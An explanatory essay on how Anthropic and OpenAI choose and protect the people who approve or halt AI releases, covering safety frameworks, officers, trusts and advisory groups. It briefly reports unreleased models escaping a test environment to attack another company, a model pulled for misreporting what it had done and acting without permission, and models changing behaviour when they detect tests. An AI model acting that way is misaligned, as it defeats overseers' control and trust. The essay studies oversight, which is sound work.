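# Choosing and protecting the people who can stop or approve an AI release inside a developer

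## What the power to stop or approve a release consists of

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because a new model might do harm, a few people inside each company have the power to approve its release or to halt its training or use. The company decides whether to fill these posts by open competition or let its chief executive choose, and whether to protect the holders from colleagues who want the model released. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and banks have faced the same choices for their own safety posts. AI developers began to publish rules for such decisions only in September 2023.

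A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve had written conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight had them for stopping development.

Most of these frameworks use thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for it. It promises not to release a model with that capability unless there are adequate safeguards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) regard thresholds as one of the few things that might lead a company to turn down its own release. They also object to companies setting the thresholds alone, and want governments, academics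 and civil society groups to take part. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, and it matters who does, because the tests rarely settle the question. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test scores inform the decision, but it is ultimately a judgement on all the evidence.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model such as Astra, which the company developed in 2026, into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for practical work, and external deployment begins when people outside the company get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so there are two obvious points at which someone can approve or stop it,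 before internal deployment and before external deployment. Training needs decisions of its own, because a run can go wrong long before anyone proposes to use the model.

With Astra, the difficulty arose during training, when OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Partly for that reason, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Under its framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, regardless of any plans for release. The finding therefore moved the decision from release to training. On 1 September,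 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given any model that rating.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI says it is building towards this. If the practice takes hold, someone will be able to withhold approval for a run to continue, as well as stop it midway.

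The move to internal use gets less notice than a public release because no customer sees it, but a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who only had the power to refuse a public launch could not have stopped this.

At the last step, external deployment, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and less than a month later scrapped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as normal business,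 on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. That makes it a rather weak test of anyone's veto, because the safety staff and the sales staff both had reason to want the release stopped.

### Approving, halting and advising

Approval authority means that a release cannot go ahead without the holder's consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it.

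Halting authority is the power to stop training, use or release that is planned or already under way. At OpenAI, working staff hold some of this authority. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security.

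People in an advisory role must make a recommendation, but someone else decides and may disregard it. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, review the evidence on a model and recommend what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

The power to approve and the power to halt differ in what happens when the holder does nothing. If the holder is unsure, slow or absent, a release that needs a signature waits, but a training run continues until someone stops it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule avoids continuing by default, because under it an unresolved doubt leads to a pause.

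The company has built a similar default into its computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that checks whether each research job may keep using a model. An instruction to stop a job takes effect within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself becomes unavailable, no job gets any model output. Control Room carries out the stop, but a person or monitoring system must still decide to give the instruction.

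### Why a power on paper may go unused

Someone with the power to stop a release may not know enough to object. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, concluded that no single team still had a full view of the risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. If so, Jain can in principle still have that full view, but she depends on what the specialists tell her.

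Even if the officer received complete and accurate reports, the tests behind them would have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour. If she suspects a problem, she may therefore have little evidence of it.

Others may also overrule or bypass her. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decision, so a cautious adviser who fails to persuade leadership could still persuade the board. But people often don't start an argument they expect to lose. These terms may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

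Fear of losing one's job is harder to document, because people who keep quiet leave little trace. The nearest thing to evidence is a dispute from the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter, in which the three worried that the company's handling of the affair had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

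The two accounts conflict, and neither side described the matter as a dispute over a blocked release, so it does not prove that people at OpenAI lose their jobs for using a veto. But even without proof, an officer who believes she might lose her post for using a veto will take that into account when deciding whether to use it.

### Two ways of choosing the holder

A developer can fill a post by competitive selection, which judges an open field of candidates against criteria stated in advance, or by discretionary appointment, in which a leader or board chooses someone without having to compare candidates or follow stated criteria. OpenAI's leadership uses discretionary appointment to choose the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group.

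The main argument for competition is that it forces whoever makes the appointment to compare candidates. A chief executive who picks a suitable colleague never finds out who else would have taken the job. Stated criteria also make favouritism easier to spot. If the post calls for experience in testing dangerous capabilities and the winner has none, other people can point it out. This matters more for a safety veto than for most jobs, because the holder may well have to refuse the person who appointed them one day.

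A leader who can appoint the officer at their own discretion can choose someone they have worked with for years and have seen under pressure. Whether a candidate gives way under pressure is hard to learn from an application and two interviews. The chief executive also has to trust the officer enough to believe her when she brings unwelcome news at bad moments. Discretionary appointments are also quick. This matters at a company that can have a successor model ready within a month of the last release, where leaving the post vacant is itself a safety risk.

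Each argument has a weakness. A leader can use private knowledge of the candidates to pick someone pliable as easily as someone stubborn. A competition is only as fair as the people who write the criteria and sit on the panel, and a leader can choose those people. The field may also be tiny, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them. The two methods can be combined, for example by letting the leader choose from a shortlist that others have drawn up. Which method finds better people is partly an empirical question, and research on hiring and public appointments is relevant to it.

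However the company chooses, it has three further things to settle:

- Qualifications are the knowledge and experience that the holder must have.
- Independence is freedom from the people whose work she judges, in reporting line, pay, budget and other duties.
- Tenure is how long she holds the post, and who can remove her and on what grounds.

Anthropic has written down what the first two might look like for outside reviewers. The external reviewers of its risk reports must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and, above all, understand how such tests can give misleading results. The people who carry out a review must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside Anthropic's management, must approve the selection. Anthropic has no comparable list for its own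 officer. An employee could not meet all of these conditions, because a salary is a financial interest, but the expertise requirement could easily apply to the officer too.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it aims to combine fresh perspectives with continuity. The arrangement also gives members who want a second term some reason to avoid displeasing the leaders they advise.

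### An officer's incentives: an illustration

The figures that follow are invented. An officer must approve a release or stop it, and she puts the probability of serious harm at p. If she approves and the harm occurs, it costs her R, through a ruined career, lawsuits and the like. If she stops the release, she loses her job with probability q, and that loss is worth D to her. On average, then, approving costs her pR and stopping costs her qD. On self-interest alone she stops the release only if

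pR > qD, which is the same as p > qD/R.

Suppose R is $1m, D is $3m and q is 0.3. Stopping the release has an expected cost of $0.9m, so she stops it only if p exceeds 0.9. She will therefore approve a release that she thinks has an 85% chance of doing serious harm. If q rises above one third, she approves even when she is certain of the harm, because qD is larger than R. If q falls to 0.05, the expected cost of stopping drops to $0.15m, and she stops the release whenever p exceeds 0.15. These differences come only from how safe her job is, since her judgement of the model is the same in each case.

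A 15% threshold is far too high for the worst harms. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the harm would cost society $200bn, and stopping the release would deprive society of $1bn in benefits. Someone who counted all of this, and ignored her own position, would stop the release at any p above 1/200, or 0.5%. The threshold for the officer with the fairly secure job is thirty times higher.

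The officer can also be too cautious. Suppose R is $10m, perhaps because the law holds her personally liable, while D is $1m and q is only 0.01. Stopping a release then costs her an expected $10,000, so she stops any release with p above 0.001. On the same assumptions about society, she blocks every release with a risk between 0.1% and 0.5%, all of which ought to go ahead. She loses almost nothing by refusing, but the people who would have benefited from the model go without it. More protection for the officer is therefore not always better, particularly when she would be heavily blamed for a bad approval.

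Several of the choices above affect terms in the formula. Secure tenure lowers q, and so does independence, if the people whose release she blocks have no say in her dismissal. Severance pay lowers D. Qualifications don't change the threshold, but they make her estimate of p more accurate. The choice between competition and discretion hardly appears in the formula, because it mostly affects what sort of person gets the post, which the model doesn't represent.

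Conscience is the largest omission. Many people would give up a job sooner than approve something they expected to kill people, and for them the true R is far above any sum of money. Reputation could push in either direction. An officer who refuses and turns out to be right may find her next job easily, but if she refuses often and for no visible reason, her colleagues may stop listening to her. If she owns shares that gain G from the release, she stops it only when pR > qD + G. For the officer with q at 0.05, shares that stand to gain $0.5m would raise the threshold for stopping from 15% to 65%.

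## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The officer shares approval authority with the chief executive. Both people known to have held the post are co-founders who held another senior job at the same time. Since 2023 the company has replaced several of the policy's fixed rules with judgement calls, so more now depends on who the officer is. The policy contains almost nothing about how to choose one.

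### The officer's six duties

After the policy's first year, Anthropic checked whether it had followed its own rules. On the web page where it logs changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, for example, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company thought the risk minimal, but it wanted more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. In version 2.0, in October 2024, it expanded the officer's duties. It rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In that version Anthropic lists six duties, and notes that there may be others:

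- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how staff carry out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

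Much of the approval happens through the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts write the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the RSO then decide on it jointly. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) afterwards.

The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagree. The most natural reading is that both must consent, which would give the RSO a veto. But the policy also has no rule on who appoints or removes the RSO. If the chief executive can do so, he can get round a veto by replacing the officer, although the board and staff would surely notice.

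The officer's duties can also conflict. The officer helps write the policy, interprets it, makes sure staff carry it out and hears complaints when they don't. Someone who has spent a year putting a safeguard in place has some motive to believe it works, and the same person must judge whether it works well enough for a release. But the officer will also know its weaknesses better than most people.

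### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed him. Both look like discretionary appointments, since the post passed from one co-founder to another and the policy doesn't require a competitive selection process.

Kaplan was probably still the officer in April 2026. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT as veto points on big advances in capabilities. This evidence is indirect and several months old. The policy names only the post, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding the officer's name.

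A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an outside recruit, which is a clear advantage. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An officer in that group can refuse the chief executive without much fear for his livelihood, so q in the illustration above is low.

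His shares, by contrast, give him a reason to approve a release, because he gains if it raises the company's value. This gain is G in the same illustration. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That reduces G, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so the remaining fifth of a founder's stake is probably still worth a great deal.

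He is also Anthropic's chief science officer, which is a further problem. Someone in that job presumably wants the company's research to succeed, but the RSO has to decide whether its results are too dangerous to use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a rule on separating risk oversight from product work, but Anthropic's policy has no such rule.

### What the policy leaves out

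The policy doesn't specify the officer's qualifications, term, pay or grounds for removal. Anthropic was much more careful in setting requirements for its external reviewers. Besides the tests of expertise and financial interest described earlier, it wants reviewers whose reputation and other incentives make them likely to be candid. For example, a review team should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success.

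Anthropic could fairly reply that the RSO isn't meant to be independent, because the officer's job is to make the policy work from the inside, with access and authority that no outsider has, while the reviewers provide the independence. But the chief executive and the RSO will usually have made their decision by the time the reviewers comment. The reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of its going to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Unless the LTBT requests a review, Anthropic has to complete a full one only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version also omits so much that outside researchers couldn't judge the conclusions.

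The RSO may also lack a protection that Anthropic gives to other staff. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, update the board every quarter and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Early in 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It is unclear whether the promise against retaliation covers an RSO who refuses to approve a release, because refusing approval is not the same as reporting a breach.

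### When other people must agree

Anthropic may conclude that a model is seriously risky but argue that it adds little danger because competitors' models already expose the world to much the same risk. The company calls this marginal risk analysis. If every developer made this argument at once, none would stop. Anthropic therefore requires the board and the LTBT to explicitly approve a Risk Report when such a comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

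This is the policy's strongest check on the RSO and the chief executive, but it depends on someone deciding that the comparison played a "major" role. The policy doesn't assign that judgement to anyone, so it presumably falls to the two people whose authority the rule would limit.

| Matter | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report, and plans that depend on it | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT hear afterwards |
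| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Board and LTBT must both approve | Chief executive and RSO review it |
| Change to the policy | Board, in consultation with the LTBT | Chief executive and RSO propose it |
| Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | Board gives its views |
| Request for an external review | LTBT | Anthropic must arrange it |

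Employees provide a looser check. Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with that clearance received the full version. The company restricted access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares with no economic value. These shares let them elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee may have a financial stake in it. Under the original arrangements in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees serve one-year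 terms. A trustee therefore needs the support of fellow trustees to serve another year, whereas a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group needs the support of the company's leaders.

The trust had four members in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*): Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Whether or not the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee, the move is awkward for a body that is supposed to be financially disinterested, because a trustee who hopes for an executive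 post has a reason to please the company. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the problem.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This matters because trustees have had to judge technical people since April 2026, when version 3.2 gave them the power to approve external reviewers. That version also let them request a review themselves. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not request one for the August 2026 Risk Report, and would have liked them to.

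The trust could protect an RSO who had fallen out with the chief executive only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, and the policy gives them no say over who serves as RSO. They also have less control over the board than the phrase "elects a majority" suggests. Head Topics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, while other shareholders, among whom the founders have most of the votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders expect to control the committee, and KSL notes that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it. In a serious dispute, the trust might be able to rely on only three of the seven votes.

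Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if its drafters didn't intend that. An RSO might do better to approach the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The policy contains no formal route for such an appeal.

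### METR's evaluators inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had increasingly close access to Anthropic. For the February 2026 Risk Report, its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

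The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company gave up its veto over their reports but can still require narrow redactions. OpenAI has since agreed to take embedded assessors too.

METR made its first big finding under the new access in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR also judged that the August Risk Report had understated this acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That may be a good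 reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of this.

The chief executive and the RSO decide whether a model goes ahead. The evaluators have no vote, but they can inform the decision or embarrass the two officials afterwards. A published warning from METR would support an RSO who wants to refuse, and it would make approval harder to defend for one who would rather approve.

### Decisions made under the policy in 2026

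Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models become dangerous faster than it can build safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Defending the change, Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

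Under the current rules, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the officer responsible for enforcing the commitment helped propose its removal.

Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on, though he gave it credit for saying so openly. The new policy calls for "strong arguments" where the old one set specific requirements, and Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes. In a companion post, Mowshowitz concluded that "the central principle is trust".

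Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original promises and argued for the change, believes the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. The argument about competitors has some force, and an unconditional pause might well be a bad rule, but even a bad rule can help an officer who wants to say no. Under the old text, the Responsible Scaling Officer could tell an impatient chief executive that the policy left them no choice, whereas now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise.

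Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the decision to let staff use Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than the company's best released one. Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The *Risk Report* also describes the review that precedes such internal deployment. In Mowshowitz's account, the review was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mainly of discussions among "key stakeholders". The evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first let staff use Model 2 only where it had better controls.

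Mowshowitz was glad to see any review at this stage, but he suggested that the main review might belong here, since internal use could pose the greatest danger. The phrase "key stakeholders" is also vague about who decided, and doesn't make clear whether the RSO had to consent or only took part in the discussion.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company had its own model, Claude, critique the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the critique disclosed that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. So people at Anthropic do argue over these reports before they come out, and this time the more cautious side won.

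Anthropic has also halted work already under way. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Most of the training then resumed. The RSO's six duties include approving development but not ordering an emergency stop, so an RSO who wanted to halt a run might have to argue that it needed fresh approval. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence to the policy.

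The largest halt came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided" and does not identify anyone who took part in the decision.

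A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. The delay is some evidence against that reading. It also shows an advantage of a flexible policy, because a company that can interpret its rules freely can be more careful than they require. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, though share prices move for many reasons.

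In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports its strategy. This is a reasonable answer to people who doubt his intentions, but less so to those who doubt the arrangement, because a chief executive who chooses to delay does not need an officer to make him, and his successor may be less willing. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The policy gives the RSO a part in that decision too, and it would be useful to know whether he or she agrees with it.

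## OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and Safety Advisory Group

In December 2025, OpenAI publicly advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run its work on catastrophic risks, whereas Anthropic passed its safety post from one co-founder to another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his choice in February 2026. By August the new head had reportedly moved to other work, and the post now seems to be empty. The Head of Preparedness never had a veto over releases, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives the formal advice on them.

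### What OpenAI advertised

Altman publicised the vacancy on X on 27 December 2025 and warned that it would be "a stressful job", according to Fortune (2025). The salary was $555,000 a year, plus equity.

In its job listing *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI sought someone to lead a small team and take charge of tests for dangerous capabilities, threat models (accounts of how a model might come to cause severe harm) and safeguards. The holder would also revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appeared and make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". This last duty comes closest to power over a release. It is advisory, but whoever interprets the tests has a good deal of influence over a decision based on them.

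OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. It also wanted experience of rigorous testing and of leading technical teams or projects involving several departments. Knowledge of specific dangers, such as biological weapons or deceptive models, was "nice to have". The list of qualifications began "You might thrive in this role if you", so none of them was strictly required.

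OpenAI wanted a Head of Preparedness who could balance scientific depth with "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines". That is a sensible requirement for someone who builds tests, but slightly worrying if the same person may have to report that the tests aren't finished. OpenAI also wanted someone who could make high-stakes judgements under uncertainty and bring colleagues to agree on safety decisions, but it did not ask for any record of standing up to an employer.

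The listing placed the post in the Safety Systems department, which Johannes Heidecke then ran, but named no line manager and set no term. Employment was at will, which broadly means that OpenAI could dismiss the holder at any time without giving a reason, and the company could change the holder's pay based on individual performance or its own results. These terms are ordinary for an executive at an American technology company. In the earlier illustration, the equity gives the holder a gain G from a release, and nothing in the terms lowers q, the chance of losing the job after stopping one.

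### Why Altman chose Dylan Scandinaro

Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic, had got the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). In his post, quoted in Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Altman said he expected OpenAI to be working with extremely powerful models soon and called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". He added that he would sleep better that night and that he and Scandinaro would work very closely on changes across the whole company.

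Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for almost three years, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, and he had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. His public record includes less than a year on AI safety. It is hard to tell from his job titles whether he had designed the kind of rigorous tests the listing mentioned, but he may well have done so at Anthropic, where much of the work is confidential.

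OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of applicants, the shortlist, how it assessed candidates or who besides Altman took part in the choice. It is also unclear whether the board had a say. Altman's phrase "best candidate I have met" suggests that he met several people and compared them, which is more than a purely discretionary appointment requires. But outsiders have only his word that the new head was the best of them, and the new head might one day have to criticise his launches.

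The appointment was therefore only partly a competitive selection. OpenAI advertised the job and stated some criteria, but Altman then seems to have chosen as he liked. Advertising probably brought in candidates he would not otherwise have considered, possibly including Scandinaro. It did much less to show that the best candidate won, because the criteria were loose and outsiders could not see how OpenAI applied them.

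The case also shows that an open call need not take long, which bears on the claim that discretionary appointments are quicker. Altman named his choice five and a half weeks after publicising the vacancy, even with the new year holiday in between. The post had been empty for most of a year by then, but the delay came before the advertisement.

### Earlier heads of the team

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 it moved him to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI did not publicly announce Madry's removal, and that Candela's departure became known through his LinkedIn post about three weeks after he stepped down. He had returned to hands-on work as a self-described intern on a team applying AI to health care.

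| Head of Preparedness | In post | Approximate length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | 2023 to July 2024 | 7 months or more | OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | 8 months | He joined a health care team |
| No known holder | About March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 months | OpenAI spread the work across several teams |
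| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | 6 months | He moved to the risks of self-improving AI |

If these dates are right, the post has had a known holder for only about 21 of the 36 months since December 2023. None of the three holders seems to have lasted a full year. That is a short time to learn how a company's tests can mislead, let alone to gain enough standing to contradict its chief executive.

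All three men moved to other work inside OpenAI, and Candela described his move as his own choice, so the moves are not evidence that the company punished anyone for caution. Madry's case looked worse to one former senior employee, who told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, and OpenAI's reasons for moving him are not public.

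### The reorganisation of July 2026

Heidecke told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left. Maxwell Zeff, who first reported the news for Wired, had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

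*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Either she had been appointed permanently or the spokesperson left the word out. OpenAI does not seem to have published criteria or a list of candidates for this post, which is senior to the one it advertised in December.

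### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided up its work as part of a "streamlining" process. OpenAI denied this, pointing to the three research leaders who report to Jain. Several outlets carried the denial, including ETV Bharat in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

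The two accounts disagree mostly about what counts as a team. Constantin notes that no one disputes the division of the work among senior staff, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Several specialists who answer to the same executive might reasonably be called a team, but they differ from a unit with its own head, whose only job is to look at catastrophic risk as a whole.

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but would now concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the Italian news agency Adnkronos' account of the same report. In February his job had been to prepare the company for severe risks of every kind, of which self-improvement is only one. He may be the research leader for self-improvement whom the spokesperson meant.

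OpenAI does not appear to have named a new Head of Preparedness or formally abolished the post. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. But in the August statement the three research leaders report to Jain, with no Head of Preparedness in between, so the post has most likely lapsed. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes a Preparedness team within Safety Systems, but OpenAI may have written it before July.

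In 2025, after Candela left, OpenAI also spread the work across several teams, and about nine months later it advertised for a new head. The episode suggests that protecting the officer against dismissal is not enough. A company can keep an officer on full pay and still remove her from release decisions by reorganising the department, so rules on tenure also need to cover abolition of the post.

### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

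The SAG remained in place after these changes, at least on paper. Its rules are in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The chief executive or someone he designates ("OpenAI Leadership" in the framework) appoints the members and the chair. The role of chair is supposed to rotate.

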